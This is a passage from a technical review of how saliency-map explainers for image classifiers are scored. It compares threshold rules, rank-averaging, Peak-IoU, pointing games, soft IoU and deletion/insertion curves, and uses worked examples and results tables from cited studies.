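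Wickstrøm and colleagues consider localisation scores harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting. That count seems too low for scores on thresholded masks, where the evaluator chooses the threshold t, the normalisation and the treatment of negative values.

They compared three explainers: Saliency; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network; and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by perturbing the input. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) and ImageNet.

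Choosing the best settings for each explainer separately lowered its score by 66% to 82% from the score at the usual settings. These percentages overstate the effect, because the area appears to be a sum over the removal steps. A digit has 784 pixels, so removing 56 at a time instead of 28 halves the number of steps. The settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP on MNIST lowered all three explainers' scores by about 52%, which is close to what halving the steps would do by itself.

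The rankings are better evidence. Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for settings that would help one explainer relative to the other two. The next table gives the rankings, best first, based on their reported scores.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Chosen for LRP | Chosen for Saliency | Chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP | LRP, Saliency, KernelSHAP | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP |
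| FashionMNIST | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP | Saliency, LRP, KernelSHAP | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP, KernelSHAP, Saliency | LRP, KernelSHAP, Saliency | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP | KernelSHAP, Saliency, LRP |
| ImageNet | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP | Saliency, LRP, KernelSHAP | Saliency, LRP, KernelSHAP | Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP |

On PneumoniaMNIST, any of the three methods can rank first, and the settings chosen for Saliency completely reverse the usual order (Kendall's tau of −1). On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency ranks first in every column. On MNIST, changing only the replacement for removed pixels, from uniform noise to blur, moves LRP from last to first.

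The study shows only that authors could manipulate a comparison. Mismatched settings can also work against a new method. In the localisation test, Dabkowski and Gal thresholded their own heat maps at t = 0.5, but they took the competing methods' error rates from Fong and Vedaldi, who had tuned the thresholds for those methods. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer still had the lowest error.

### Ranking across settings

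As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the M explainers under each setting, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages the results:

Mean Resilience Rank = (1 / number of settings) × Σ (rank under each setting / M)

Lower scores are better in this test, so a lower average rank is also better. Over all four datasets, the average rank is 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for Saliency. Saliency therefore comes last, although it came first on three of the four datasets at the usual settings.

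However, the paper gives LRP an average rank of 0.26 on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.00, which is inconsistent. With three explainers, each setting can contribute only 0, 0.33 or 0.67, so an average of 0.26 requires a mix of ranks and the standard deviation can't be zero. The ImageNet ranks also fit poorly with the search results. If LRP usually beat Saliency there, the search for settings that favour LRP should have found one that put it ahead.

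Even with correct figures, the method's ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores and depend on which explainers are compared. The evaluator also still chooses which settings to average over. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that testing every combination takes a lot of computation.

The Mean Resilience Rank can also be calculated across heat-map thresholds. In Aksoy's skin-lesion study, XRAI ranked first, first and second at t = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while LIME ranked fourth, second and first. If the best explainer is ranked 0, XRAI scores 0.05 and LIME 0.19, which puts XRAI clearly ahead. If the evaluator leaves out t = 0.3, the two tie at 0.07.

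## Fixed or adaptive: the arguments for each rule

An evaluator who averages ranks over many thresholds still has to choose which thresholds to include, and most comparisons report only one mask per heat map. To produce that mask, the evaluator can apply the same t to every heat map, compute t from each map's own values, or choose t using annotations. There are reasonable arguments for each approach, but the three approaches measure different things.

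### The case for a fixed value

With a fixed threshold, anyone who has the heat maps and knows the normalisation and the treatment of negative values can reproduce every mask from a single number. A fixed threshold also needs no annotated images, which is an advantage in medicine, where a radiologist may have to draw each outline. If the evaluator sets the value before seeing any results, nobody can adjust it to favour a new explainer.

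Another argument for a fixed threshold is that users may see the mask at only one cut. If a hospital's software outlines every region above half of the heat map's maximum, the doctor sees that mask even when a threshold of 0.2 would have given a better one. On this view, badly scaled values are a defect in the explainer, and tuning the threshold would hide it.

Finally, 0.5 is a natural threshold for a network trained to output 1 for object pixels and 0 for all others, because it lies halfway between the two targets.

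The first argument supports any rule that a paper states in full, because Otsu's rule and the top-k rule also return the same mask every time. A threshold set in advance isn't necessarily neutral, because the usual values of 20% and 15% of the maximum come from the papers that introduced CAM and Grad-CAM and may suit those explainers better than others.

The argument about users applies only if the display applies a threshold. Many displays show the whole heat map in continuous colours, so no single mask matches what the user sees. If the software applies a threshold, the evaluator should use the same threshold and normalisation, which means using 0.5 only if the software does.

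The radar study *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* shows how a shared threshold could affect explainers unequally. It chose 45% of the maximum for its own explainer from example pictures, without reporting localisation scores. It also compared six explainers by eye on 14 images of ships and aircraft. Grad-CAM and other methods designed for ordinary photographs spread their high values too widely, while Self-Matching CAM's highest values often covered only part of the target. A 45% threshold would probably make the first group's masks too large and Self-Matching CAM's too small. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold for each image as future work.

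### What 0.5 means

If a network outputs well-calibrated probabilities, a value of 0.5 means that a pixel is equally likely to be object or background. Thresholding at 0.5 minimises the expected number of misclassified pixels, but it doesn't generally maximise Dice or IoU.

Suppose the mask M has an expected overlap T with an object of expected size |G|, and the evaluator considers adding one more pixel, which belongs to the object with probability p. If we treat expected counts as actual counts, adding the pixel raises Dice when

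2(T + p) / (|M| + |G| + 1) > 2T / (|M| + |G|)

which simplifies to

p > T / (|M| + |G|) = Dice / 2

The best cut is therefore half of the best Dice score that the map allows. If that score is 0.8, the best cut is 0.4. The best cut is 0.5 only when the map allows a perfect mask. The best cut for IoU is the same, because IoU and Dice rank masks on a single image in the same order.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several threshold rules in *AutoThreshold* on networks that outline objects directly. When the training and test images came from the same collection of polyp photographs, t = 0.5 gave a Dice score of 0.8903 and a value tuned on validation images gave 0.8902. When they trained a network to recognise roads in one collection of street scenes and tested it on another, tuning raised Dice from 0.8795 to 0.9067. So 0.5 can be a poor choice when the test images differ from the training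 images, even for networks whose outputs are trained towards 0 and 1.

The exact threshold matters little if almost every pixel is close to 0 or 1. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) asked image generators to paint a named object white and everything else black. For one generator, Nano Banana 2, they compared thresholds of 128 and 225 on a 0–255 scale (t = 0.50 and t = 0.88). The average IoU over six benchmarks was 68.2 at the lower threshold and 68.0 at the higher one.

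Most explainers have no such guarantee, because their raw values are not probabilities. Min-max normalisation rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, but 0.5 is then only the midpoint between that map's lowest and highest values. That midpoint need not fall at the edge of the object, or mean the same thing for a Grad-CAM map as for a LIME map. Even an explainer that naturally produces values between 0 and 1 may need a different threshold, as Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks did.

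Min-max normalisation also gives every heat map a pixel with the value 1, unless all its values are equal. A map with raw values between 0.010 and 0.012 ends up with the same range as one with values between 0 and 10. A fixed t therefore marks some region even if the raw map contains almost no evidence for the class.

### Rules that compute t from the heat map

Adaptive rules do not need 0.5 to mean the same thing for every explainer, but each works well only on certain kinds of heat map. For example, a heat map of a 100-pixel image might give the value 1 to the 5 pixels of a small object and evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.6 to the other 95. Every object pixel then ranks above every background pixel, and any threshold t above 0.6 gives an IoU of 1.

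| Rule | t | Pixels kept | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, 0.5 | 0.50 | 21 | 0.24 |
| Top 20% of pixels | 0.51 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Top 5% of pixels | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 80% of the energy | 0.29 | 54 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 47 | 0.11 |
| Twice the mean | 0.67 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Otsu's rule | 0.36 | 43 | 0.12 |

The top-k rule works well when k is close to the object's share of the image. Gascoigne-Burns and Katsigiannis compared it with fixed thresholds in *A Localisation Study of Deep Learning Models for Chest X-ray Image Classification*, using 984 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. They tested two classifiers, R38LM and CheXNet, and four explainers from the CAM family, each with and without smoothing.

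Their main fixed rule, a common choice for this dataset, keeps values between 60 and 180 on a scale from 0 to 255, so it leaves out the hottest pixels. This does little harm when the next step is to draw a box, because the kept pixels in a smooth heat map usually form a ring around the peak, and the box around that ring is the same as for a plain threshold of t = 0.24. The second fixed rule keeps values from 180 to 255 (t = 0.71). Its IoU was almost half that of the first rule on R38LM, but similar on CheXNet.

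Keeping the top 10%, 12.5% or 15% of pixels gave a higher IoU than either fixed range, for every explainer and both classifiers. Gascoigne-Burns and Katsigiannis conclude that localisation seems to depend more on the thresholding scheme than on the explainer. The comparison somewhat favours top-k, because they tried eight values of k but only two fixed ranges, and chose 12.5% for their final results using the same annotated X-rays.

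Changing the rule did not always change which method ranked first. On R38LM, smoothed Eigen-CAM ranked first under the two fixed ranges and with masks covering 10% to 20% of the image. On CheXNet, smoothed CAM and smoothed Grad-CAM narrowly beat smoothed Eigen-CAM with masks of 15% or less.

The results also show a drawback of using one k for objects of different sizes. At 12.5%, all the boxes for enlarged hearts on R38LM had an IoU above 0.1, but none of the boxes for nodules did on either classifier. If the kept pixels form one region, the box around them covers at least 12.5% of the X-ray. An object that covers less than 1.25% then can't reach an IoU of 0.1, however well the explainer finds it. An earlier study used the fixed range from 60 to 180 and got an IoU above 0.1 for 13.9% of nodules, although with a different network.

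**Share of energy.** An energy rule suits an explainer that puts a predictable share of its total value on the object. In the example, the object's pixels hold only 15% of the total, because weak values add up over a large background. To reach 80%, the mask must include 49 background pixels. No single share would have suited all of Fong and Vedaldi's explainers, whose best settings ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

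**Multiple of the mean.** The mean is a sensible threshold when most of the image has values near zero and the object's values are much higher. In the example, the background raises the mean to 0.335, and 42 background pixels still exceed it. Twice the mean gives a perfect mask here, and it is a common threshold in salient-object detection, which looks for the most eye-catching object in a photograph. But if an object with values near 1 fills well over half the image, twice the mean exceeds 1 and the mask is empty.

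**Otsu's rule** works well when the values form two clear groups and neither group is too small. The example has two groups, but the object has too few pixels to influence the split. Separating it from the background gives a between-class variance of 0.023, while cutting the background near its middle gives 0.032, so the rule makes the second cut.

The rule suits the black-and-white masks of Di and colleagues much better, and it had the highest average IoU of their four rules, at 68.8. K-means clustering with two groups had the lowest, at 67.3. For grey values, k-means and Otsu's rule aim at the same split, so the 4.5-point gap between them on one benchmark probably comes from the implementation. Each benchmark had only 100 images in this test, so a few failures could produce a gap that large.

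### Otsu's rule on chest X-rays, and an unstated rule for transformers

Otsu's rule is common in tests on chest X-rays. *SHAMSUL* (2023), a comparison of explainers including LIME and SHAP, uses it to set a threshold for each disease before computing mean IoU. The original evaluation on CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines, also applied Otsu's rule after min-max normalisation. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) scored its heat maps with the official CheXlocalize code.

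The original CheXlocalize evaluation also tested thresholds tuned for each disease on validation images. In the comparison with radiologists, the two schemes did not differ significantly. This suggests that the gap between explainers and radiologists doesn't depend on which scheme is used, but it doesn't show that the explainers would rank in the same order under both.

Otsu's rule needs no labels, but the same evaluation used labels in other steps. The researchers blurred the maps of Integrated Gradients and two other explainers before thresholding, and used annotated validation images to choose the amount of blur. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth and needed no blurring.

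In chest X-rays, the object may also be absent, because the patient may not have the disease in question. For one analysis, the CheXlocalize researchers added a second cut-off, on the classifier's probability, and left the mask empty below it. *MedicalPatchNet* includes false alarms and missed cases in its mean IoU. A false alarm scores zero at every t, because the X-ray has no outline to overlap. The paper compares its own classifier with explainers applied to a different network, so part of any difference in mean IoU may reflect classification errors.

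An adaptive rule is reproducible only if the paper gives its formula. Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability in AI-Based Applications*, compared six explainers for a vision transformer by measuring how much their masks overlap. They set negative values to zero, normalised the maps and applied "dynamic thresholding". The paper gives no formula for this last step, although they published their code.

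The missing formula matters because one of their two scores depends heavily on mask size. This score, the coverage ratio, is the share of one mask that lies inside another:

CR(M₁, M₂) = |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁|

If two masks were independent, the expected ratio would equal M₂'s share of the image, so a larger M₂ gives a higher ratio. Grobrügge and colleagues found that the explainer Beyond Attention produced compact masks that often lay inside those of other explainers, especially the broad masks of attention rollout. Some of that difference in mask size may come from the threshold rule rather than the explainers.

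### Rules that use annotations

Tuning t for each explainer on annotated images, as Fong and Vedaldi did, removes much of the advantage an explainer gets when its heat-map values happen to suit a particular threshold. This method requires outlines or boxes for the images, and the resulting score reflects how the explainer performs after tuning. A user who runs the explainer with default settings may get much worse results unless the paper publishes the tuned threshold.

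Wu and colleagues' polyp experiments show how much a score can change with the way annotations are used. They trained and tuned everything on one collection, Kvasir-SEG, and then also tested on four others. The table gives mean Dice, with the four weighted equally. The figure for the best single t on these four is an average of the published scores.

| Rule | Annotations used to set t | Kvasir-SEG | Four other collections |
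|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, 0.5 | none | 0.8903 | 0.6087 |
| Otsu's rule | none | 0.8912 | 0.6239 |
| One value, tuned on validation images | Kvasir-SEG | 0.8902 | 0.6080 |
| Learned rule | Kvasir-SEG | 0.8885 | 0.6324 |
| Best single t for each collection | test collection | 0.8904 | 0.6116 |
| Oracle for each image | each test image | 0.9238 | 0.7151 |

These are the outputs of a segmentation network, not explanations, so the exact gains may not carry over. In the last two rows, the oracle that chose one threshold for each collection using that collection's labels raised Dice by only 0.004 over the tuned value on the four new collections. The oracle that chose a separate threshold for each image raised it by another 0.104.

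Both kinds of oracle leak label information into the score, but the per-image oracle uses each image's own outline to choose its threshold. Suppose explainer A has IoUs of 0.6 and 0.2 on two images at t = 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.6 at t = 0.6, while explainer B scores 0.5 on both images at either threshold. With one threshold for both images, B averages 0.5 and A averages 0.4. With a per-image oracle, A averages 0.6 and B stays at 0.5, but nobody could choose A's thresholds without the outlines.

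The brain-tumour study *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* uses an oracle of this kind. For each test scan and explainer, it tries percentile thresholds from 70 to 97 and keeps the one whose mask has the highest Dice score against the true tumour outline. It then removes regions smaller than 50 pixels and fills small gaps. Each percentile keeps a fixed share of the pixels, so the search is in effect a top-k rule that uses the true outline to choose the mask's size.

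The paper recommends masks from heat maps partly because they need no extra segmentation training data, which would help clinics that have few outlines. But a clinic can't run this algorithm on a new patient, because the algorithm needs the tumour outline as an input. The classifier also learned from tumour outlines. The masks supply the anatomical details for reports written by language models, so the reports on the test scans also depend on the true outlines.

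The study tested all three explainers over the same range of percentiles, and Grad-CAM++ led by a wide margin, so it may well come first under a fairer rule too. The scores are upper limits, and an evaluator should not compare them with scores from a fixed or tuned threshold. A fairer test would choose one percentile for each explainer on separate scans and then apply it unchanged to the test scans.

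### Learning the threshold

The learned rule of Wu and colleagues is meant to gain some of the oracle's advantage without using the test outlines. For each annotated training image, they sort the pixels into 128 bins by value and record how much of the image in each bin is object and how much is background. A small network learns to predict these amounts from 61 statistics of the map, including its mean, quantiles and histogram.

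For a new image, the method adds up the predicted amounts above each candidate threshold. The sums give the expected area of correctly marked object (TP), wrongly marked background (FP) and missed object (FN), and from these a predicted Dice score:

Predicted Dice(t) = 2 TP(t) / (2 TP(t) + FP(t) + FN(t))

The method uses the t with the highest prediction. It can also favour precision or recall by changing this formula, without retraining.

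On Kvasir-SEG, the learned rule did slightly worse than a fixed 0.5. On the other four collections, it beat Otsu's rule by 0.0085, with a 95% interval from 0.0028 to 0.0150. When images were weighted equally rather than collections, the gain was 0.0060 and the interval just included zero. The learned rule also beat Otsu's rule in all three repeats with newly trained networks. The advantage is probably real on these images, but it is small, and the rule still falls well short of the oracle.

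A simpler network that predicted the best threshold directly scored 0.6059 on the new collections, which was lower than the score for a fixed threshold of 0.5. One likely reason is that 11.7% of the images had several separate ranges of near-best thresholds, where a prediction that averages two good values can land in the poor range between them.

Wu and colleagues did not test explainers, and several conditions would have to hold for the method to work on heat maps:

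- The evaluator needs annotated images for each explainer, and probably for each classifier, because both affect the distribution of values. The polyp experiment used 700 outlines for training and 100 for validation.
- The distribution of values has to contain information about the object's size. A segmentation network learns to give high values to the whole object, so a larger object usually produces more high values. A classifier may need only a dog's face, and the heat map may then look much the same whether the rest of the dog fills the picture or not.
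- The relation between values and outlines has to hold on new images as well as on the training images.
- The score has to follow from pixel counts on each image. Dice and IoU do, but box accuracy also depends on where the pixels lie.

Even if all of this held, the learned rule would select thresholds for their overlap with the outline. If the classifier relied on the spoon rather than the chocolate sauce, the rule would still select the threshold that best fitted the sauce. The score would also depend on both the explainer and the threshold network, so a good threshold network could hide differences between explainers.

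### Matching the rule to the question

To test the heat map as the user sees it, the evaluator should keep the explainer's default settings and the display's own threshold, which may be a fixed value or, if the software includes it, Otsu's rule. It is then right for the scale of the values to affect the score. Tuning the threshold on annotations would produce a result that the user never sees.

The evaluator can use the top-k rule to test whether the explainer ranks object pixels above background pixels, but should report results for several values of k. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all mask sizes, on X-rays of collapsed lungs. The best explainer, XRAI, scored 0.224. A map that ignores the test image and averages the outlines from other X-rays scored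 0.142 and did as well as or better than most explainers. If an explainer orders pixels that poorly, no threshold can produce a good mask.

To find the best mask that a user could obtain, the evaluator should tune the threshold t for each explainer on separate annotated images and report how many images were needed. An oracle threshold for the whole test set gives an upper limit on what one shared value can achieve, and an oracle threshold for each image gives the upper limit for that image's heat map.

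## Scores that avoid a single threshold

The rules in the last section all reduce a heat map to one mask. Other scores use every possible threshold, or none at all, but depending on the score, the result can still change with the scale of the heat map's values, the size of the object, or how the model responds to altered images.

Two 100-pixel heat maps from an earlier section help to show the differences. The object covers 20 pixels in both.

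- Map A gives 5 object pixels the value 1.0, and 13 object pixels and 2 background pixels the value 0.3.
- Map B gives 1 object pixel the value 1.0, 15 object pixels 0.8 and 16 background pixels 0.6.

All other pixels are 0.

### Peak IoU and the position of the peak

In *Rethinking Localization Map*, Zhang and colleagues threshold each map at many evenly spaced values and take two numbers from the resulting IoU curve. Peak-IoU is the highest IoU on the curve, or the score at the oracle threshold. Peak-T is the threshold where it occurs, on a scale from 0 to 255. They prefer maps with high values of both. A high Peak-IoU means that some threshold recovers the object well, and a high Peak-T means that the object looks bright in the displayed map.

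Maps A and B rank differently on the two numbers. A has the higher peak (0.82 against 0.80), but its best mask disappears above t = 0.3, while B's lasts until t = 0.8.

Preferring a high Peak-T favors maps in which the whole object has values near the maximum, even if the classifier relied mainly on an animal's face. Rescaling a map can also raise its Peak-T. CAM's Peak-T on the test images was 38, or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the square root of every value would raise it to 0.39, or about 98, without changing Peak-IoU. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which highlights pixels whose internal features resemble those of the brightest pixels, raised CAM's Peak-T only to 93. But it also raised Peak-IoU from 50.13 to 55.67, which is much better evidence of improvement.

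Zhang and colleagues also want the object to stand out from the background, but Peak-T doesn't measure this. Map B has a high Peak-T even though 16 of its background pixels are almost as bright as the object. A better measure of contrast is the width of the range of thresholds that give the best mask, which is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, is the same kind of score as PxAP. For a single image, it depends only on pixel order. Missed object pixels lower the score because they enter the mask late, when precision is low. Map A scores 0.855 and map B scores 0.840.

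AP changes with the size of the object. Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of the object's pixels and 10% of the background's. If the object fills half the image, precision is 0.89. If it fills 5%, precision is 0.30, although the map separates object from background equally well. AP values from datasets with different object sizes are therefore hard to compare.

AP and Peak-IoU can also rank the same methods differently. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet test images, before they applied their own method.

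| Training method | AP | Peak-IoU | Peak-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACoL | 68.64 | 51.90 | 65 |
| SPG | 71.53 | 51.76 | 37 |
| HaS | 71.07 | 51.44 | 38 |
| CutMix | 70.45 | 50.97 | 34 |
| CAM | 71.06 | 50.13 | 38 |
| ADL | 70.19 | 49.96 | 42 |

ACoL ranks first on Peak-IoU and last on AP, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.20 (calculated from the table). The best and worst Peak-IoU scores differ by less than two points, and the order in the paper's text doesn't match its table, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. After Zhang and colleagues applied their method to all six, the Peak-IoU scores spanned almost six points and tau rose to 0.87. ADL then had the highest Peak-T (144) but the lowest Peak-IoU, which is another reason not to treat Peak-T as a measure of accuracy.

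*CE-FAM* (2025), which explains classifiers through concepts such as "leg" or "wood", computes IoU for the top n% of pixels as n varies and takes the area under the resulting curve. Unlike Aksoy's AUC-IoU, this area depends only on pixel order. It still needs a correction for object size, because even a perfect ordering gives an area of 0.42 for an object that covers 20% of the image and 0.17 for one that covers 5%.

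### The two pointing games

The ordinary pointing game uses only the highest-valued pixel. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explainers for object detectors, describes averaging the hit rate over the object categories. Maps A and B both score a hit, so they get the same score. One extreme background pixel can turn a hit into a miss, however good the rest of the map is.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that always choosing the centre of the image does well at the pointing game. The result also depends on how negative values are treated. *Playing the network backward* (2026) takes absolute values before finding the highest pixel, which turns a hit into a miss if the highest object pixel is 0.8 and a background pixel is −0.9.

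The energy-based version scores a heat map by the share of its total value that lies on the object. (The formula printed in *Score-CAM* has the same numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1. *CE-FAM* prints the version described in *Score-CAM*'s text.) Map A scores 0.94 and map B 0.58, because almost half of B's total lies on the background. But a map whose only non-zero pixel is inside the object would score 1. The energy score resembles precision without recall, since it favours small maps inside the object and does not penalise missed parts.

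The scale of the values also affects it. Karagoz and colleagues use a more general formula, which raises each value to a power α:

Soft pointing game = Σ s(i)^α over pixels in G / Σ s(i)^α over all pixels

With α = 1 this is the energy score, and as α grows it approaches the ordinary pointing game. For the ten-pixel heat map in the first section, the score is 0.72 with α = 0.5, 0.78 with α = 1 and 0.85 with α = 2. Squaring an explainer's values can therefore raise its score when the highest values are on the object, although the order of the pixels stays the same.

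Wang and colleagues tested eight explainers with the energy score on 500 ImageNet photographs. They left out photographs where the object filled more than half the image, because these are poor tests of localisation. Score-CAM, their own explainer, put 63.7% of its energy inside the annotated box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 44.7% for Integrated Gradients. RISE, which adds up random masks weighted by the class score, came last with 36.3%. It may have scored low partly because every mask adds a positive amount, so background pixels keep some value unless the evaluator subtracts the minimum.

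The energy score can still follow the same trend as IoU, as *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) found for models that process images and text.

### Soft IoU as an average over thresholds

Soft IoU replaces the counts in the ordinary formula with heat-map values. With G(i) = 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, Karagoz and colleagues define it as

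Soft IoU = Σ min(s(i), G(i)) / Σ max(s(i), G(i))

If all values lie between 0 and 1, this simplifies to

Soft IoU = (total value inside the object) / (object area + total value outside it)

A map gets a soft IoU of 1 only if every object pixel is 1 and every background pixel is 0. If the object pixels are all 0.5 and the background is 0, any threshold up to 0.5 gives a perfect mask, but the soft IoU is only 0.5.

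Soft IoU has a close link to thresholding. A pixel with the value 0.3 enters the mask at 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The total value inside the object therefore equals the average overlap between mask and object over all these thresholds, and the denominator equals the average area that the two cover together:

Soft IoU = (average of |M ∩ G| over t) / (average of |M ∪ G| over t)

The energy score is likewise the average overlap divided by the average mask size. Both scores give equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1, so, like AUC-IoU, they treat equal steps in t as equally important. Map B has a higher soft IoU than map A (0.439 vs. 0.432), but taking the square root of both maps reverses the order (0.45 vs. 0.57).

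### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores that need no chosen threshold. Mass accuracy is the energy score with a pixel-level outline in place of a box. Rank accuracy is a top-k rule with k set to the object's size in each image:

Rank accuracy = (number of the top K pixels that lie in G) / K, where K = |G|

The mask and the object then have the same area, so precision, recall and Dice all equal the rank accuracy r, and IoU equals r / (2 − r). Map A scores 0.90 and map B 0.80.

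Like an oracle threshold, the rule uses the annotation, but only for the size of the mask and not for its position.

Mass accuracy requires only that most of the relevance lie on the object, not that it match the object's whole surface. Arras and colleagues say this of rank accuracy too, but a perfect rank accuracy requires the top K pixels to fill the object exactly, so an explainer that highlights only a dog's face can lose points.

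They tested the scores on computer-generated scenes of three to ten solid shapes, using a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The plain background carries no information about the answer, so the target object's outline is easier to defend as ground truth than in a photograph. As a check, they scored colour questions alone, where the answer can only come from the object itself. The scores of the three best explainers rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network also relied on the target object for other questions.

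The table shows eight of the 11 explainers, scored on correctly answered questions about one object. "Large" means the object has more than 1,000 pixels.

| Explainer | Mass, all | Rank, all | Mass, large | Rank, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
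| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The rankings of the 11 explainers by mass accuracy and by rank accuracy agree more closely on all objects (Kendall's tau 0.85) than on large ones (0.62). These values were calculated from the paper's means, with ties counted as neither agreement nor reversal. LRP is first or joint first in every ranking. On large objects, the plain gradient is fourth on mass accuracy but tied for eighth on rank accuracy, probably because it puts a few very high values on the object and orders the remaining pixels poorly.

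Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. Arras and colleagues tuned each explainer separately for each score, including how it merged the red, green and blue values at each pixel. For mass accuracy, the best merging methods squared the values. Squaring concentrates a map's total on its highest pixels, which raises the score if those pixels lie on the object, but it can't change the pixel order that rank accuracy uses.

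Studies that use the same formula can also rank explainers differently. Wang and colleagues' energy test and Arras and colleagues' mass test have four explainers in common. Grad-CAM ranks first of the four in the energy test and last in the mass test, while Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient keep the same order. The studies used different networks and images, and one marked objects with boxes while the other used outlines. Grad-CAM's coarse maps probably lower its score more on small shapes than on photographs with larger objects.

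*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses rank accuracy, with the same K, and treats it as a measure of agreement with an expert's outline rather than of usefulness to people.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion scores don't require a single heat-map threshold. The evaluator removes or restores pixels in order of importance and tracks how the class score changes. Insertion often starts from a blurred image. A good explainer has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

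The deletion and insertion scores use only the order of the pixels' saliency values, not the size of the gaps between them. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) took one Score-CAM map and exaggerated these gaps by different amounts. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to sharply focused, but all had the same two scores.

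To measure what these scores miss, Gomez and colleagues added two kinds of score. Sparsity is the maximum of the normalised map divided by its mean. Deletion correlation compares each region's heat-map value with the fall in the class score when the evaluator removes that region, and insertion correlation does the same for restored regions. They tested five explainers on a bird classifier:

| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Sparsity | Deletion correlation |
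|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 6.73 | 0.35 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 5.96 | 0.32 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 8.54 | 0.36 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 6.63 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 5.28 | 0.35 |

Kendall's tau between the deletion and insertion rankings is 0.60. RISE ranks fourth in both but has by far the highest deletion correlation, so its values matched the model's response better than its pixel order would suggest. Insertion correlations were all between −0.12 and −0.04, so on that test the values carried almost no information about the size of the effect.

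Deletion and insertion also assume that the model reacts sensibly to altered images. Gomez and colleagues found that masking 40% of an image already moved the network's internal representation far from those of ordinary photographs, while blurring moved it less.

The values that replace deleted pixels can also change the ranking. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, ranked nine explainers and three maps that explain nothing: random values, an edge filter and a centred Gaussian. They replaced pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value. For pixel-by-pixel deletion, Kendall's tau between rankings with different replacements was sometimes below 0.2. Deleting whole patches gave much more stable rankings, with tau above 0.85. But both kinds of deletion ranked the random map well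 on one network, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily valid.

Huang and Liu add the heat-map values to an insertion test. At each of several cuts, they multiply the class probability on the restored pixels by those pixels' share of the map's total value, and they average the products. This penalises weak values spread over the background, but the evaluator must choose how far down the ranking the cuts go.

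### Choosing between the assumptions

The table compares the scores, assuming that any rescaling preserves the pixel order and is the same for every image.

| Score | Affected by order-preserving rescaling | Affected by object size | Penalises missed object area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-IoU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peak-T | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Precision-recall area | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pointing game | No | Yes | No |
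| Energy-based pointing game, mass accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft IoU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank accuracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion and insertion | No | Indirectly | Only if the model relies on it |

Object size matters partly because it sets the score an explainer can get by chance. If an object covers 30% of an image, a map of random values scores about 0.30 on precision-recall area, rank accuracy and both pointing games. Very large annotated regions therefore cause the same problem for mass accuracy as for IoU, as *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes. Evaluators can reveal this problem by reporting a random map's score next to the explainers' scores.

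Removing the threshold therefore replaces one assumption with another, and which is easier to defend depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For testing whether explainers separate the object from the background, a score based on pixel order is easier to defend because different explainers' values have no common unit. Precision-recall area covers every mask size, while rank accuracy is simpler but tests only one size per image.

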